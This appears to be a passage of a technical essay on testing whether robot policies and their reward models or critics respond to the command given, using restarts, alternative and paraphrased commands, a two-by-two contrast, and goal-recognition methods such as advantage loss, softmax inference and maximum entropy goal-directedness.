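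Adding or subtracting Φ can't recover the task value from this estimate, because the language part now depends on all future scores. The language part also differs between actions, so it can indicate which action the reward model scores higher. To get the task value, the observer needs a separate critic trained only on the task reward.

### How accurate critics are

So far I have assumed that critics learn the right number — an assumption that the evidence does not support.

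In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained agents on simulated walking tasks and tested their critics on states held out from training. The critics' estimates closely matched their training targets but were off by about 50% from the agents' actual returns. The error came partly from the targets, which the training algorithms built from the critic's own earlier estimates. Yet agents trained without a critic earned almost ten times less reward, so a critic can be very useful in training even if it estimates returns poorly.

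Action-value critics often overestimate. Suppose reaching for either of two handles has a true value of 0.6, and each estimate is independently and equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. Each estimate is unbiased, but the higher of the two is 0.7 three times out of four and 0.5 otherwise, an average of 0.65. Temporal-difference learning then passes the extra 0.05 back to earlier states. Double DQN, by van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, reduces the problem by choosing the action with one network and evaluating it with another. A later method, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate.

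Taking the lower of two value estimates doesn't always prevent overestimation. Liu and colleagues examined HIL-SERL, which takes the lower estimate and lets a human take over the robot arm during training. Across five tasks, the critic's estimates during poor behaviour before a human intervention were on average 0.019 to 0.114 higher than the observed returns. The true overestimate is probably larger, because all these episodes ended in success after human help, and the robot alone would have done worse.

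Their method, PACT, lowers the critic's targets in those stretches. Its estimates ended up 0.042 to 0.152 below the observed returns, further off than HIL-SERL's on four of the five tasks, yet the average success rate rose from 58.0% to 82.5%. PACT also trains the actor directly on the human corrections, so the critic doesn't account for all of the improvement, but here too the less accurate estimates gave the better training signal.

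Some of the most careful measurements come from language models that learn to solve mathematics problems. The state is the text so far, so researchers can return to any point exactly by feeding the text back in. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) generated 256 continuations from each step of a solution and took the share of correct answers as the true value. It then tested the critic trained by PPO, a widely used training algorithm. The share of the critic's estimates within 0.05 of the true value started low and reached only 65%. Sampling noise explains a little of the shortfall, since even a perfect critic would fall outside that margin about one time in ten when the true chance of a correct answer is 50%. When the critic had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew as a solution went on.

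By the usual measure, these critics looked healthy. That measure is explained variance, which *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) defines as

EV = 1 − Var(R − V̂) / Var(R)

where R is the final outcome. The critics in *VinePPO* scored 0.7 to 0.9. To see how this can mislead, suppose half of all cabinets have a jammed drawer, and the robot succeeds 90% of the time with a free drawer and 10% with a jammed one. A critic that detects the jam in the first image and then gives a constant 0.9 or 0.1 has an explained variance of 0.64. Its trace is flat in every episode, whatever the robot does. Explained variance also ignores constant errors, so a critic that is 0.2 too high everywhere gets the same score as one that is right.

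Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found this kind of flat trace in practice. The true chance of a correct answer often jumped from one step to the next while the critic's estimate hardly moved, and sometimes it moved the wrong way. They trace part of the problem to the training target. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, every step of an episode has the same target R, and the average squared error splits into two parts:

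average of (V̂_t − R)² = (mean of V̂ − R)² + variance of V̂ within the episode

Suppose the estimates in a successful episode are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their mean squared error against the return of 1 is 0.31. A constant estimate of 0.5 has an error of 0.25, so training on this episode pushes the critic towards constant estimates even if the true values rose. With unlimited data, other episodes would correct this, but real training runs have limited data.

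Li and colleagues also found the effect outside language, in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. The effect got worse as the grid grew. Training the critic on only three or four well-spaced steps per solution reduced its error by 11% to 36%, depending on the point in the solution. *Hista and Numca* (2026) reports a similar collapse, in which estimates shrink towards the average reward for the problem. *TPPO* (2026) shows that when the critic's estimate falls between two points but the true value rises, the training algorithm ranks those points in the wrong order.

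There is less evidence for physical robots. *Mulligan* (2026) used recorded data to fit critics for 16 earlier policies and compared the critics' estimates with success rates measured on the robot. The rank correlation was 0.54, so the estimates could often distinguish strong policies from weak ones but couldn't reliably rank similar ones.

### Calibrating a critic by restarting

Given this record, an observer should measure a critic's accuracy before relying on its numbers. In a simulator, the procedure is as follows.

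1. Store complete states at regular points in a sample of episodes, including some in which the upper drawer opens. A complete state includes velocities, the time remaining and any memory that the policy carries. Li and colleagues used 64 solutions with 19 intermediate points in each.
2. Restart from each state many times, with the same policy, the same command and the same randomness in the choice of actions. Li and colleagues started with 128 runs and added 64 at a time, up to 256. They stopped early if the 95% confidence interval for the success rate was within ±0.04.
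3. Compute the return of each run, using the discount factor and rewards that the critic trained on, and take the mean. Record the success rate and the time to success as well, since these separate chance from delay.
4. Subtract the mean return from the critic's estimate. If the critic trained with a potential, either include the language reward in the returns or add Φ back to the estimate, but not both.
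5. Compare the changes between neighbouring points too. A flat critic can have a small average error and still miss every turning point.

Suppose the command is "open the middle drawer", the gripper is on the upper handle, and the critic estimates the value at 0.62. In 128 restarts from this state, the robot opens the middle drawer 32 times, typically after 17 steps. With γ = 0.99, the mean return is about 0.25 × 0.84 = 0.21, so the estimate is 0.41 too high. An error like this in wrong-drawer states matters more to the observer than a low average error over all states.

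With 64 episodes and 19 points, the full procedure takes at least 155,648 runs, about 31 times the number of episodes in one training run of the drawer experiment. Testing 20 well-chosen states with 128 runs each takes only 2,560. The margin of error is about ±0.09 where the true chance is 50%, which is small enough to detect an error of 0.41.

Nobody can return a physical robot to exactly the same state. A person can reset the drawers and the arm by hand, but 20 runs from one position give the mean return only to within about ±0.2. Another way to test the critic is to group recorded moments by its estimate. If the critic is accurate, moments with estimates between 0.7 and 0.8 should have a mean return in that range. This tests the critic only on average, and because moments from the same episode share an outcome, the sample size is the number of episodes, not moments.

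A gap can also appear when the estimate fits its training data well. In the earlier example of the slipping gripper, the estimate is 0.7 because most of the data came from a human, but restarts with the robot in control would give 0.25. As a prediction of what the robot will do, the estimate is wrong by 0.45 whatever the cause. The cause does affect how to fix it, because more training on the same data would not change the gap, while new episodes from the current policy would close it.

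## Comparing the given command with other commands

A score of 0.8 under "open the middle drawer" may depend on the middle drawer opening, or on any drawer opening. An observer can find out which by scoring the same behaviour under a command that names a different drawer, and can then test the robot itself by giving it that command.

### Re-scoring a recorded episode

The simplest comparison uses a recording of one episode, so it needs no new robot runs. An evaluator replaces "middle" with "upper" in the command and runs the reward model again on the same frames with the same settings. Any gap between the new trace and the original comes from the change in command. If the robot opened the middle drawer and the reward model works, the two traces should start close together and separate as the gripper nears the middle handle.

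*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), from DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, is an early example. The agents act in the Playroom, a set of simulated rooms with toys and furniture, where one player gives an instruction and another carries it out. The reward model is a discriminator that learns to distinguish recordings of people from recordings of the agent. It uses a short video clip and the instruction to estimate the probability D that the behaviour is human, and the agent receives a reward of −ln(1 − D).

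In the published episode, the agent was told to "take the white robot and place it on the bed", and did so. The reward rose when it found the robot and again when it put the robot on the bed. The researchers then changed the colour in the instruction and re-ran the discriminator over the same episode. (The text gives the new colour as red, the figure caption as blue.) The agent's handling of the white robot earned much less reward under the changed instruction.

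Both traces were high at the beginning, however, because the agent was still waiting for its command and the discriminator could not yet distinguish it from a person. The formula gives a reward of 0.69 when D is 0.5, which indicates complete uncertainty, but only 0.11 when D is 0.1. The early reward therefore has nothing to do with the command, and an observer should compare traces only from the moment the command arrives.

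This is a single episode, and the alternative command was easy to reject. The room contained no red robot, so a reward model could have scored the new command low just because the toy was missing, regardless of what the agent did. Part of the discriminator's training was the similar task of telling whether images and an instruction came from the same episode. A command naming another toy in the room would have been a harder test.

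An observer can also re-score an episode with a critic that takes the command as an input, but the result means something different because V(s, "upper") predicts what would happen if the robot followed "open the upper drawer" from state s onward. Before the arm moves, a capable robot should have a high value under both commands, so a small difference between the values early in an episode is not a fault in the critic. If the critic was trained with potential-based reward shaping, the observer should add each command's potential back to its value before comparing the two.

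### Agents that succeed without the command

Re-scoring a recording under other commands tests the reward model or the critic, not the agent. A robot that opens the middle drawer under every command produces the same recording as one that opens it because it was told to.

Robots can succeed nearly as often without commands as with them. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language-action models, which are policies that turn camera images and a command into movements. One such policy, trained on images alone, succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for a policy that also received the commands. This doesn't prove that the second policy ignored its commands, since the two were trained separately. But a success rate of 47.8% on these tasks is very weak evidence that a robot is using its commands.

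Lian and colleagues repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks:

| LIBERO suite | Success with commands | Success without commands |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites, each scene has only one task, so the image is enough to identify it. In the Goal suite, the same scene has several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, so the policy without commands has no way to identify the right one.

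They explain this with an inequality from information theory:

I(c; a | s) ≤ H(c | s)

The left side is how much information the command and the action share, given the scene. The right side is how uncertain the command is, given the scene. If the training data always pair our cabinet with "open the middle drawer", the right side is zero, and the robot gains nothing by using the command. If the commands are split evenly between the middle and upper drawers, the right side is 1 bit. If 95% name the middle drawer and 5% the upper, it is only 0.29 bits, and a robot that always opens the middle drawer is right 95% of the time. The same reasoning applies to a critic trained on those episodes.

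Another possible test is to blank out the commands for a policy that was trained with them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for three policies on LIBERO. Average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5 and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 can therefore often succeed without a command.

A large drop is harder to interpret. On the Spatial suite, π0 fell to 28.0% when given a blank command, although the policy that Lian and colleagues trained without commands reached 90.2%. The images evidently contain enough information to do the tasks, so the blank command may have disrupted π0 just because it was an unusual input. An alternative command is a more ordinary input, and using one also lets researchers see where the robot goes instead.

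The Playroom is one environment where it is hard for an agent to succeed without the command. People gave 320,144 different instructions in its randomly generated rooms. Human raters judged that an agent trained purely by imitation succeeded in 20% of episodes, while one trained the same way but without language succeeded in less than 5%.

### The two-by-two test

To test the agent and the reward model together:

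1. Choose a starting state from which the robot could carry out either command.
2. Run the robot several times under "open the middle drawer" and several times under "open the upper drawer", always from that state.
3. Score every run under both commands, regardless of which one the robot received.
4. Average the scores for each combination of command given and command used for scoring.

The four averages form a table. If the robot follows its commands and the reward model can tell the drawers apart, it might look like this:

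| Command given to the robot | Scored under "middle" | Scored under "upper" |
|---|---|---|
| "middle" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "upper" | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The diagonal contrast is the average of the two cells where the commands match, minus the average of the two where they differ. Here it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Now suppose the robot always opens the upper drawer:

| Command given to the robot | Scored under "middle" | Scored under "upper" |
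|---|---|---|
| "middle" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| "upper" | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The matching cells are 0.2 and 0.8, and so are the other two, so the contrast is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Finally, suppose the reward model ignores the command and gives a high score whenever a drawer opens:

| Command given to the robot | Scored under "middle" | Scored under "upper" |
|---|---|---|
| "middle" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "upper" | 0.8 | 0.8 |

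The contrast is again 0, but the columns distinguish this case from the previous one. When the robot always opens the upper drawer, the "upper" column is 0.6 higher than the "middle" column, so the score depends on the command. When the reward model ignores the command, the columns are identical, so this score could not show that the robot was following commands even if it followed every one perfectly.

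Unequal columns don't prove that the reward model works. A model that gave every video 0.8 under "upper" and 0.2 under "middle" would produce the same table as a working model scoring the robot that always opens the upper drawer. The observer can rule this out by scoring some reference episodes where they already know which drawer opened.

Suppose every run opens exactly one of the two drawers. Let p_m be the share of "middle" runs that open the middle drawer, p_u the share of "upper" runs that open the upper one, and d the contrast that the reward model gives on the reference episodes. If its scores depend only on the command and on which drawer opened, then

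contrast = d × (p_m + p_u − 1)

The first factor, d, describes the reward model, and the second describes the robot. d is 0 for the reward model that ignores the command. The second factor is 0 for the robot that always opens the upper drawer, because p_m is 0 and p_u is 1. A contrast near zero shows only that at least one factor is small, but the reference episodes show whether d is small.

Constant biases cancel in the contrast. If every score under "upper" is 0.1 too high, one matching cell and one non-matching cell rise by the same amount. The same happens if one drawer always looks better on camera.

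The comparison needs a fair number of runs. If d = 0.6 and the robot picks a drawer at random, ten runs per command give the contrast only to within about ±0.26, and forty give it to within about ±0.13.

### Reference scores for the drawer task

Luo and colleagues have published the scores needed to calculate d for the drawer task. They took 3,584 simulated episodes from seven policies and re-scored them with Robometer, changing only the instruction. These are the average success probabilities:

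| What the robot did | Scored under "open the middle drawer" | Scored under "open the top drawer" |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.747 |
| Opened the upper drawer instead | 0.619 | 0.602 |

This gives d = 0.641 − 0.683, or about −0.04. In this scene, Robometer would therefore give a negative contrast even to a robot that always opened the drawer it was told to open.

Robometer gave "open the bottom drawer" an even higher score, 0.761, for episodes in which the middle drawer opened. The upper drawer is partly open from the start, which could make "open the top drawer" look half done in any video, but that wouldn't explain the high score for "open the bottom drawer". Luo and colleagues conclude that Robometer doesn't connect the drawer's name to the drawer in the picture. RoboReward-8B did no better. For the command "open the top drawer", it gave an average grade of 4.91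 to episodes that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the upper one.

Trying to correct such a model by subtracting the score under the alternative command from the score under the given one made the results worse here. A randomly chosen success has a higher Robometer score than a randomly chosen wrong-drawer failure 58% of the time before the subtraction, but only 19% of the time after it.

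### What robots do under a different command

If the reward model can't tell the drawers apart, the observer can still run the robot under both commands and record what it does. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark called LIBERO-CF for this purpose. It keeps the LIBERO scenes but assigns 50 new commands that are possible in them and that the policies rarely or never encountered in those scenes during training. They ran each task 50 times and recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the command and whether the robot completed the command. They also recorded how often the robot went for the task it had learned in that scene instead. The results, averaged over four suites, were:

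| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the command | Went for the old task's object | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

The last two columns matter most. These robots often carried out the old task competently when told to do something else, so at least part of the problem is that the command had too little influence. A low completion rate alone would not show this, because the new tasks could have been too difficult.

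Fang and colleagues checked this by removing the old task's object from the scenes in one suite. With the same commands, the average success rate for three of the policies rose from 20% to 40%, so the robots could do some of the new tasks once the familiar object was gone. A lack of skill probably explains many of the remaining failures.

They also ran π0.5 on a physical arm in front of three identical white cups, which is close to our drawer problem. They trained it further on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one each for the left and right cups. Each command then got ten trials:

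| Command | Went for the middle cup | Went for the left cup | Went for the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| "middle" | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| "left" | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| "right" | 7 | 0 | 3 |

An observer who tested only "middle" would have seen the robot choose the correct cup in all ten trials and grasp it successfully in nine, and might well have concluded that the robot follows commands. For the middle and left cups, the robot's factor in the formula is 1.0 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.2. This is above zero, so the command may have had some effect, but ten trials per command are too few to be sure.

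One likely cause is the balance of training data, which Glossop, Chen and colleagues tried to correct in *CAST* (2025). They used a vision-language model to propose other commands that a robot could have followed at various points in existing recordings, and a simpler policy to generate matching movements. The same image then appears in training with several commands and different movements. They compared a policy trained this way with a standard one on a physical arm, in six tasks with ten trials each.

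With no other objects around, the standard policy succeeded in 32 of 60 trials and the CAST policy in 35. With distracting objects in the scene, the standard policy's successes fell to 19, while the CAST policy had 32 according to the sum of its individual results, or 35 according to the total printed in the paper. The policies differed almost entirely in the scenes with distracting objects, where the command was needed.

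Three of those tasks differ only in where the mushroom should go:

| Command, with distractors | Standard policy | CAST policy |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the mushroom in the pot" | 0/10 | 8/10 |
| "Put the mushroom on the cloth" | 0/10 | 2/10 |
| "Put the mushroom on the plate" | 8/10 | 4/10 |

The standard policy looks twice as good when judged on the plate command alone. The three rows together suggest that the robot habitually uses the plate, though the table doesn't record where the mushroom went in the failed trials. Glossop and colleagues describe the standard policy as often wavering between the options.

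The standard policy did respond to some commands, however. In a separate navigation experiment, it succeeded in all five attempts at moving to the left of a pillar and all five at moving to the right. The CAST policy succeeded in one of five attempts in each direction. If the robot started from the same place for both commands, the standard policy must have used the command. An agent can follow one pair of commands and ignore another, so any conclusion about whether it follows commands should name the pairs tested.

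### Choosing the alternatives

A good alternative command is possible in the scene and differs from the given one in a single respect. Most of these examples come from the physical tests by Fang and colleagues:

| What differs | Given command | Alternative command |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "Pick up the coke" | "Pick up the sprite" |
| Place of the object | "Pick up the cup in the middle" | "Pick up the cup on the left" |
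| Destination | "Put the cup on the plate" | "Put the cup in the basket" |
| Order | Apple onto the tray first, banana second | Banana first, apple second |
| Only the wording | "Open the middle drawer" | "Pull out the drawer in the middle" |

An alternative command that differs too much from the given one makes the test too easy. Under "pick up the cup", Robometer's average score for the drawer episodes fell below 0.02. An observer who tried only that alternative would conclude that the reward model responds to the command, when it responds to the type of task but not to which drawer the command names.

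The agent also needs the skill to carry out the alternative. If our robot has never opened an upper drawer, its failure to open one on command is weak evidence about whether it tried. Ideally it has practised both tasks equally often from the same starting position, which the observer can confirm by counting the commands in the training data. The alternative shouldn't already be fulfilled at the start. If the upper drawer is partly open, the observer should shut it or require a further 20 mm of movement.

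The reward model's input must also show the difference. Once the apple and the banana are both on the tray, the final picture is the same whichever went first. A model that scores only the last frame will give equal scores under both commands, however well it handles language. The robot can still have placed them in the wrong order. Fang and colleagues found that π0.5 often kept to the order it had learned when told to reverse it. When told to put only the apple on the tray, it frequently added the banana too.

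Comparing the given command with one alternative isn't enough, because results vary with the kind of change. In LIBERO-CF, π0 touched the named object 70.9% of the time in the suite whose commands named former background objects, but 6.0% of the time in another suite whose commands named different objects.

A vision-language model can draft a list of alternative commands. For manipulation tasks, Glossop and colleagues gave a model the current image, the original instructions and the steps completed so far, and asked it for short new instructions in a similar style, such as to use a different object or place an object differently. A person should check the results, because human judges considered only about 70% of the alternative commands in their navigation data correct. Many of the errors were about how the robot's movement related to the scene.

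### Paraphrases as a control

Changing "middle" to "upper" changes both the wording and the meaning of the command, and either change may affect the score. A paraphrase separates the two effects because it changes only the wording, so the score should stay the same.

This control matters because many reward models fail it. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,390 recordings of physical robots and 21,673 paraphrases verified to keep the meaning. The paraphrases replace words, rearrange the sentence, or switch between describing the action and describing its goal. Rewording alone could change the verdict on the same recording from failure to success. The effect grew as the wording moved further from the original, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. Models trained as reward models on robot recordings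 were much more stable, which is a good reason to prefer them to a prompted general-purpose model for this test.

It isn't enough for the score to stay the same when the command is paraphrased, since a reward model that ignores the command entirely would do that too. The score should also change when the command names a different drawer.

For each of 14 physical tasks, *D&A* (2026) scores successful and failed episodes under one handwritten instruction and nine paraphrases. A language model wrote the paraphrases from the instruction and the first frame of the episode. The frame is useful because some paraphrases are correct only in a particular scene. For example, "the second drawer from the top" means the middle drawer in a cabinet with three drawers, but not in one with five.

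For our robot, an observer could write five wordings of each command and score a recording of the middle drawer opening under all ten. Suppose the "middle" wordings score between 0.70 and 0.82 and the "upper" wordings between 0.25 and 0.45, so that every "middle" wording scores higher than every "upper" one. If the drawer's name made no difference, this would happen in only one of 252 possible arrangements. But if the "middle" wordings ranged from 0.40 to 0.82, a single "upper" score of 0.45 would not be evidence that the reward model distinguishes the drawers.

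The robot test needs the same control. If the robot goes to the upper drawer both when told "open the upper drawer" and when told "pull out the drawer in the middle", the first result may have been a reaction to unfamiliar wording. The observer should spread the runs in the two-by-two test across several wordings of each command and check that the robot's choice of drawer depends on the command's meaning.

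## Testing the agent's choices of action against the command

Counting which drawer the robot opens under each command leaves out episodes in which it opens neither, but the robot's movements in those episodes are still evidence of which drawer it was trying to open.

A rising value is weaker evidence, because value can rise without the robot choosing anything that serves the command. If someone bumps the cabinet and the middle drawer slides open a little, the value under "open the middle drawer" goes up even though the arm hasn't moved. It also goes up as the arm approaches the cabinet, but so does the value under "open the upper drawer". To tell which of the two commands the robot is following, an observer has to look at what it chose when it could have chosen something else.

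### What an action gives up

The advantage, Q − V, is the value of taking an action in a state minus the value of the state. For this test, V and Q must be the optimal values, V* and Q*, which describe an agent that carries out the command as well as possible. Since V* is the value of the best available action, the advantage is 0 for that action and negative for any worse one.

Suppose the gripper is halfway between the two handles, two moves from either. After those moves, one more action opens the drawer and earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, this position is worth 0.9² = 0.81 under both commands. Under "open the middle drawer", the options compare as follows:

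- Moving down, towards the middle handle, leads to a state worth 0.9. The action value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the robot loses nothing.
- Moving up leads to a state worth 0.729. The action value is 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656, so the robot loses about 0.154.

The sum of these losses over an episode is the cumulative advantage loss:

L(c) = Σ_t [V*(s_t, c) − Q*(s_t, a_t, c)]

A robot that moves up twice, to the upper handle, loses 0.154 and then 0.139 under "middle", about 0.292 in total. Under "upper", it loses nothing for the same two moves.

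The advantage also separates choice from luck. The change in value at each step, including any reward, has two parts:

r_t + γV*(s_(t+1), c) − V*(s_t, c) = [Q*(s_t, a_t, c) − V*(s_t, c)] + [r_t + γV*(s_(t+1), c) − Q*(s_t, a_t, c)]

The first bracket is the advantage of the chosen action. The second is how much better or worse the outcome was than the average outcome after that action. When the gripper closes on the middle handle and slips off, the value falls, but the whole drop is in the second bracket. A robot with a weak grip can fail repeatedly without adding to its loss, as long as the values take its grip into account.

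The robot's own critic is the wrong source for these values. If a robot always moves up, a perfect critic for that robot gives V equal to the Q of moving up, so the robot's advantage loss is zero under every command.

In a simulator, an observer can instead train a separate agent for each command and use its action values. In a small world with known rules, Q-iteration can compute them exactly by repeatedly setting each Q to the reward plus γ times the best Q in the next state. Both methods need a reward for each command. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, trained a network to produce this reward from the command and the agent's camera images, using ten demonstrations per task in simulated houses. If that network mistakes one drawer for another, the action values based on its rewards will contain the same error.

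The values may not need to be very accurate. In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022) trained one Q-function per candidate goal on small puzzles and grids, with only 500 episodes each, and compared recorded behaviour with each Q-function. Their best measure picked the right goal out of four in all 30 problems when the recordings were complete and optimal, and in 25 of 30 when 90% of the steps were missing. It did worse when the agent also made wasted moves.

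### From losses to a probability

A loss of 0.292 doesn't say how confident an observer should be. For that, one needs a model of how often an agent pursuing a command would make such a choice. A common one is the softmax:

P(a | s, c) = exp(β Q*(s, a, c)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q*(s, a′, c))

The sum runs over all available actions. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better ones. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at a very high β it almost always takes the best action.

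If the gripper at the halfway point can only move up or down, and β is 6.5, the gap of 0.154 gives "up" a probability of 0.731 under the upper-drawer command and 0.269 under the middle-drawer command. Bayes' rule then combines the choices:

P(c | actions) ∝ P(c) × Π_t P(a_t | s_t, c)

Suppose the observer tells the robot to open the middle drawer in three episodes that all start from the halfway point, and the robot's first move is up each time. The probability of three such moves is 0.731³ = 0.391 if the robot is pursuing "upper" and 0.269³ = 0.0195 if it is pursuing "middle". If both commands were equally likely beforehand, the odds are about 20 to 1 that the robot is pursuing "upper" rather than the command it was given, a posterior probability of 0.95.

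That 0.95 depends heavily on β. With β = 1, the same three moves give only 0.61, and with β = 20 the odds are over 10,000 to 1. An observer should estimate β from other episodes, where it is clear which drawer the agent was after, and report how the answer changes with β. The prior matters too. An observer who starts out 90% sure that the robot obeys ends up at 0.69 for "upper". Equal priors seem fairer here, since the test is meant to find out whether the robot obeys.

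The formula can also count the same evidence several times, because it treats every action as an independent choice, while an arm that has started moving up tends to keep moving up. Ten such moves, each with the same two probabilities, would give odds of about 22,000 to 1 even if the robot made only one decision. Counting one choice per fork, or one per episode, is safer.

Real robot arms choose from a continuous range of movements, not just "up" or "down". Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025), in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, handle this by training an actor for each candidate goal and measuring how far the observed movement is from what each actor would do. In one version, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the actor's average movement. They tested the method on a simulated robot arm reaching for one of two to four coloured spheres. The actors don't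 have to be optimal, as long as each one resembles an agent pursuing its own goal more than it resembles an agent pursuing another.

### The options an agent passed up

Psychologists proposed much the same calculation to explain how people work out what others want. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 participants a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. At various points along the path, the participants rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each goal.

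In one maze, a solid wall blocked the direct route. The dot went around it, which was the shortest way to both A and B, and participants rated the two about equally likely to be its destination. In another maze, the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. The dot made the same moves, but participants thought B much less likely, because a dot going to B would have used the gap.

The softmax model's correlation with these ratings was 0.97 when it allowed for the dot changing its goal along the way, and 0.82 when it assumed a single fixed goal. This is evidence about how people judge behaviour, and doesn't show that they would judge a robot correctly. But a robot might also change goals, for example by trying the middle handle, slipping off, and then settling for the upper one. A single posterior for the whole episode would hide the switch, so the observer should also compute posteriors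 for separate stretches of the episode.

Computer scientists working on goal recognition reached a similar method after starting with a stricter one. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, kept a candidate goal only if an optimal plan for it fitted the observed actions, so one inefficient detour could rule out every candidate. Their next version, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), ranks the goals instead. For each goal, it compares the cost of an optimal plan that includes the observed actions with the cost of an optimal plan that doesn't.

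Ramírez and Geffner give an example in which the cumulative advantage loss misses evidence about the agent's goal. An agent on a grid can move only horizontally or vertically. One goal is straight above it, and two others are above it but off to the left and right. The agent moves up, which is an optimal first step towards all three goals, so the loss is zero for each. But an agent heading for the left or right goal could just as well have started by moving sideways towards it, while an agent heading straight up had no equally good alternative. The move is therefore stronger evidence for the goal straight above. The sum of losses leaves this evidence out, but the softmax includes it by dividing probability among equally good actions.

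Which options look good to an agent also depends on what it knows. *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (2011) considers an agent searching three drawers for item A, item B or both. The agent overlooks an item in an open drawer 20% of the time. It opens drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. Going back makes sense because drawer 1 was the most likely place for A and the agent may have missed it the first time, though the move would look wasteful to an observer who knew the drawer was empty. After these moves, the method raises the probability that the agent is looking for A from 0.4 to 0.53. It lowers the probability for B from 0.4 to 0.31, and for both from 0.2 to 0.16. Similarly, if our robot's camera can't see the middle handle from where it starts, the robot's values should reflect that.

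### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Bayes' rule ranks the candidates, but it doesn't show whether the best one explains the behaviour better than chance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that does, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

The measure starts from a candidate goal, written as a utility function that says how good each outcome is. An agent could pursue this goal with any degree of skill. For each level of average utility that an agent could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it, so as to assume as little as possible about the agent. When the agent knows the full state, these policies are softmax policies with different values of β. (The action values inside them assume that the agent will be just as erratic later on.) MEG is the score of whichever policy best predicts the agent's actual choices:

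MEG = max_β E[ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

Here π_β is the softmax policy, |A| is the number of available actions, and the average is over the agent's own behaviour. The second term subtracts the score of a purely random guess.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8:

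0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The maximum grows with the number of choices, so scores from tasks of different lengths aren't comparable.

For an agent that takes commands, MacDermott and colleagues point out that the utility function should depend on the command as well as on the outcome. The following scores treat the choice of drawer as a single decision and assume that the robot receives each command half the time:

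| Robot | MEG towards "the drawer named in the command is open" | MEG towards "the upper drawer is open" |
|---|---|---|
| Always opens the drawer it was told to | 0.69 | 0 |
| Opens the drawer it was told to 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always opens the upper drawer | 0 | 0.69 |

The second robot, the incompetent one, gets a positive score for a goal it often misses, because MEG fits β to the agent and so doesn't require optimal behaviour. However, a less skilled robot scores lower, and one that tries hard but chooses no better than chance scores 0.

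The score also depends on which mistakes an agent makes. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top and wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. The optimal agent scored 37.8 for the environment's reward. An agent that usually took the best action but acted at random 10% of the time scored only 2.4, and one that acted at random 50% of the time scored 0.20. The cliff probably explains the steep initial drop. A softmax agent rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, so an agent that makes them as readily as minor ones fits the softmax model badly, even if it heads for the goal nearly all the time.

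At the other extreme, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. A robot that always opens the drawer it was told not to open would look perfectly goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest fixing this by making the score negative when the agent does worse than chance, and an observer testing obedience should do so.

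*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) deals with incompetence more directly, by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means that the agent does as well as it can, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Suppose a robot with a weak grip could open the middle drawer in at most 50% of its attempts, and random movements would open it in 10%. If the robot succeeds in 40%, it scores 0.75, because 40% is three quarters of the way from 10% to 50%. The difficulty is measuring the ability separately, for example by testing how often the robot can hold on to a handle when its gripper starts there.

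### When choices don't settle it

Many actions serve both commands. Moving towards the cabinet is equally likely under "middle" and "upper", so it leaves the odds unchanged. Nageris and colleagues found that in two of their grid problems, an optimal agent could take six of its nine steps before an observer could tell which goal it was heading for. For our robot, it makes sense to start the arm close to the cabinet and halfway between the handles, so that even the first move helps show which command it is following.

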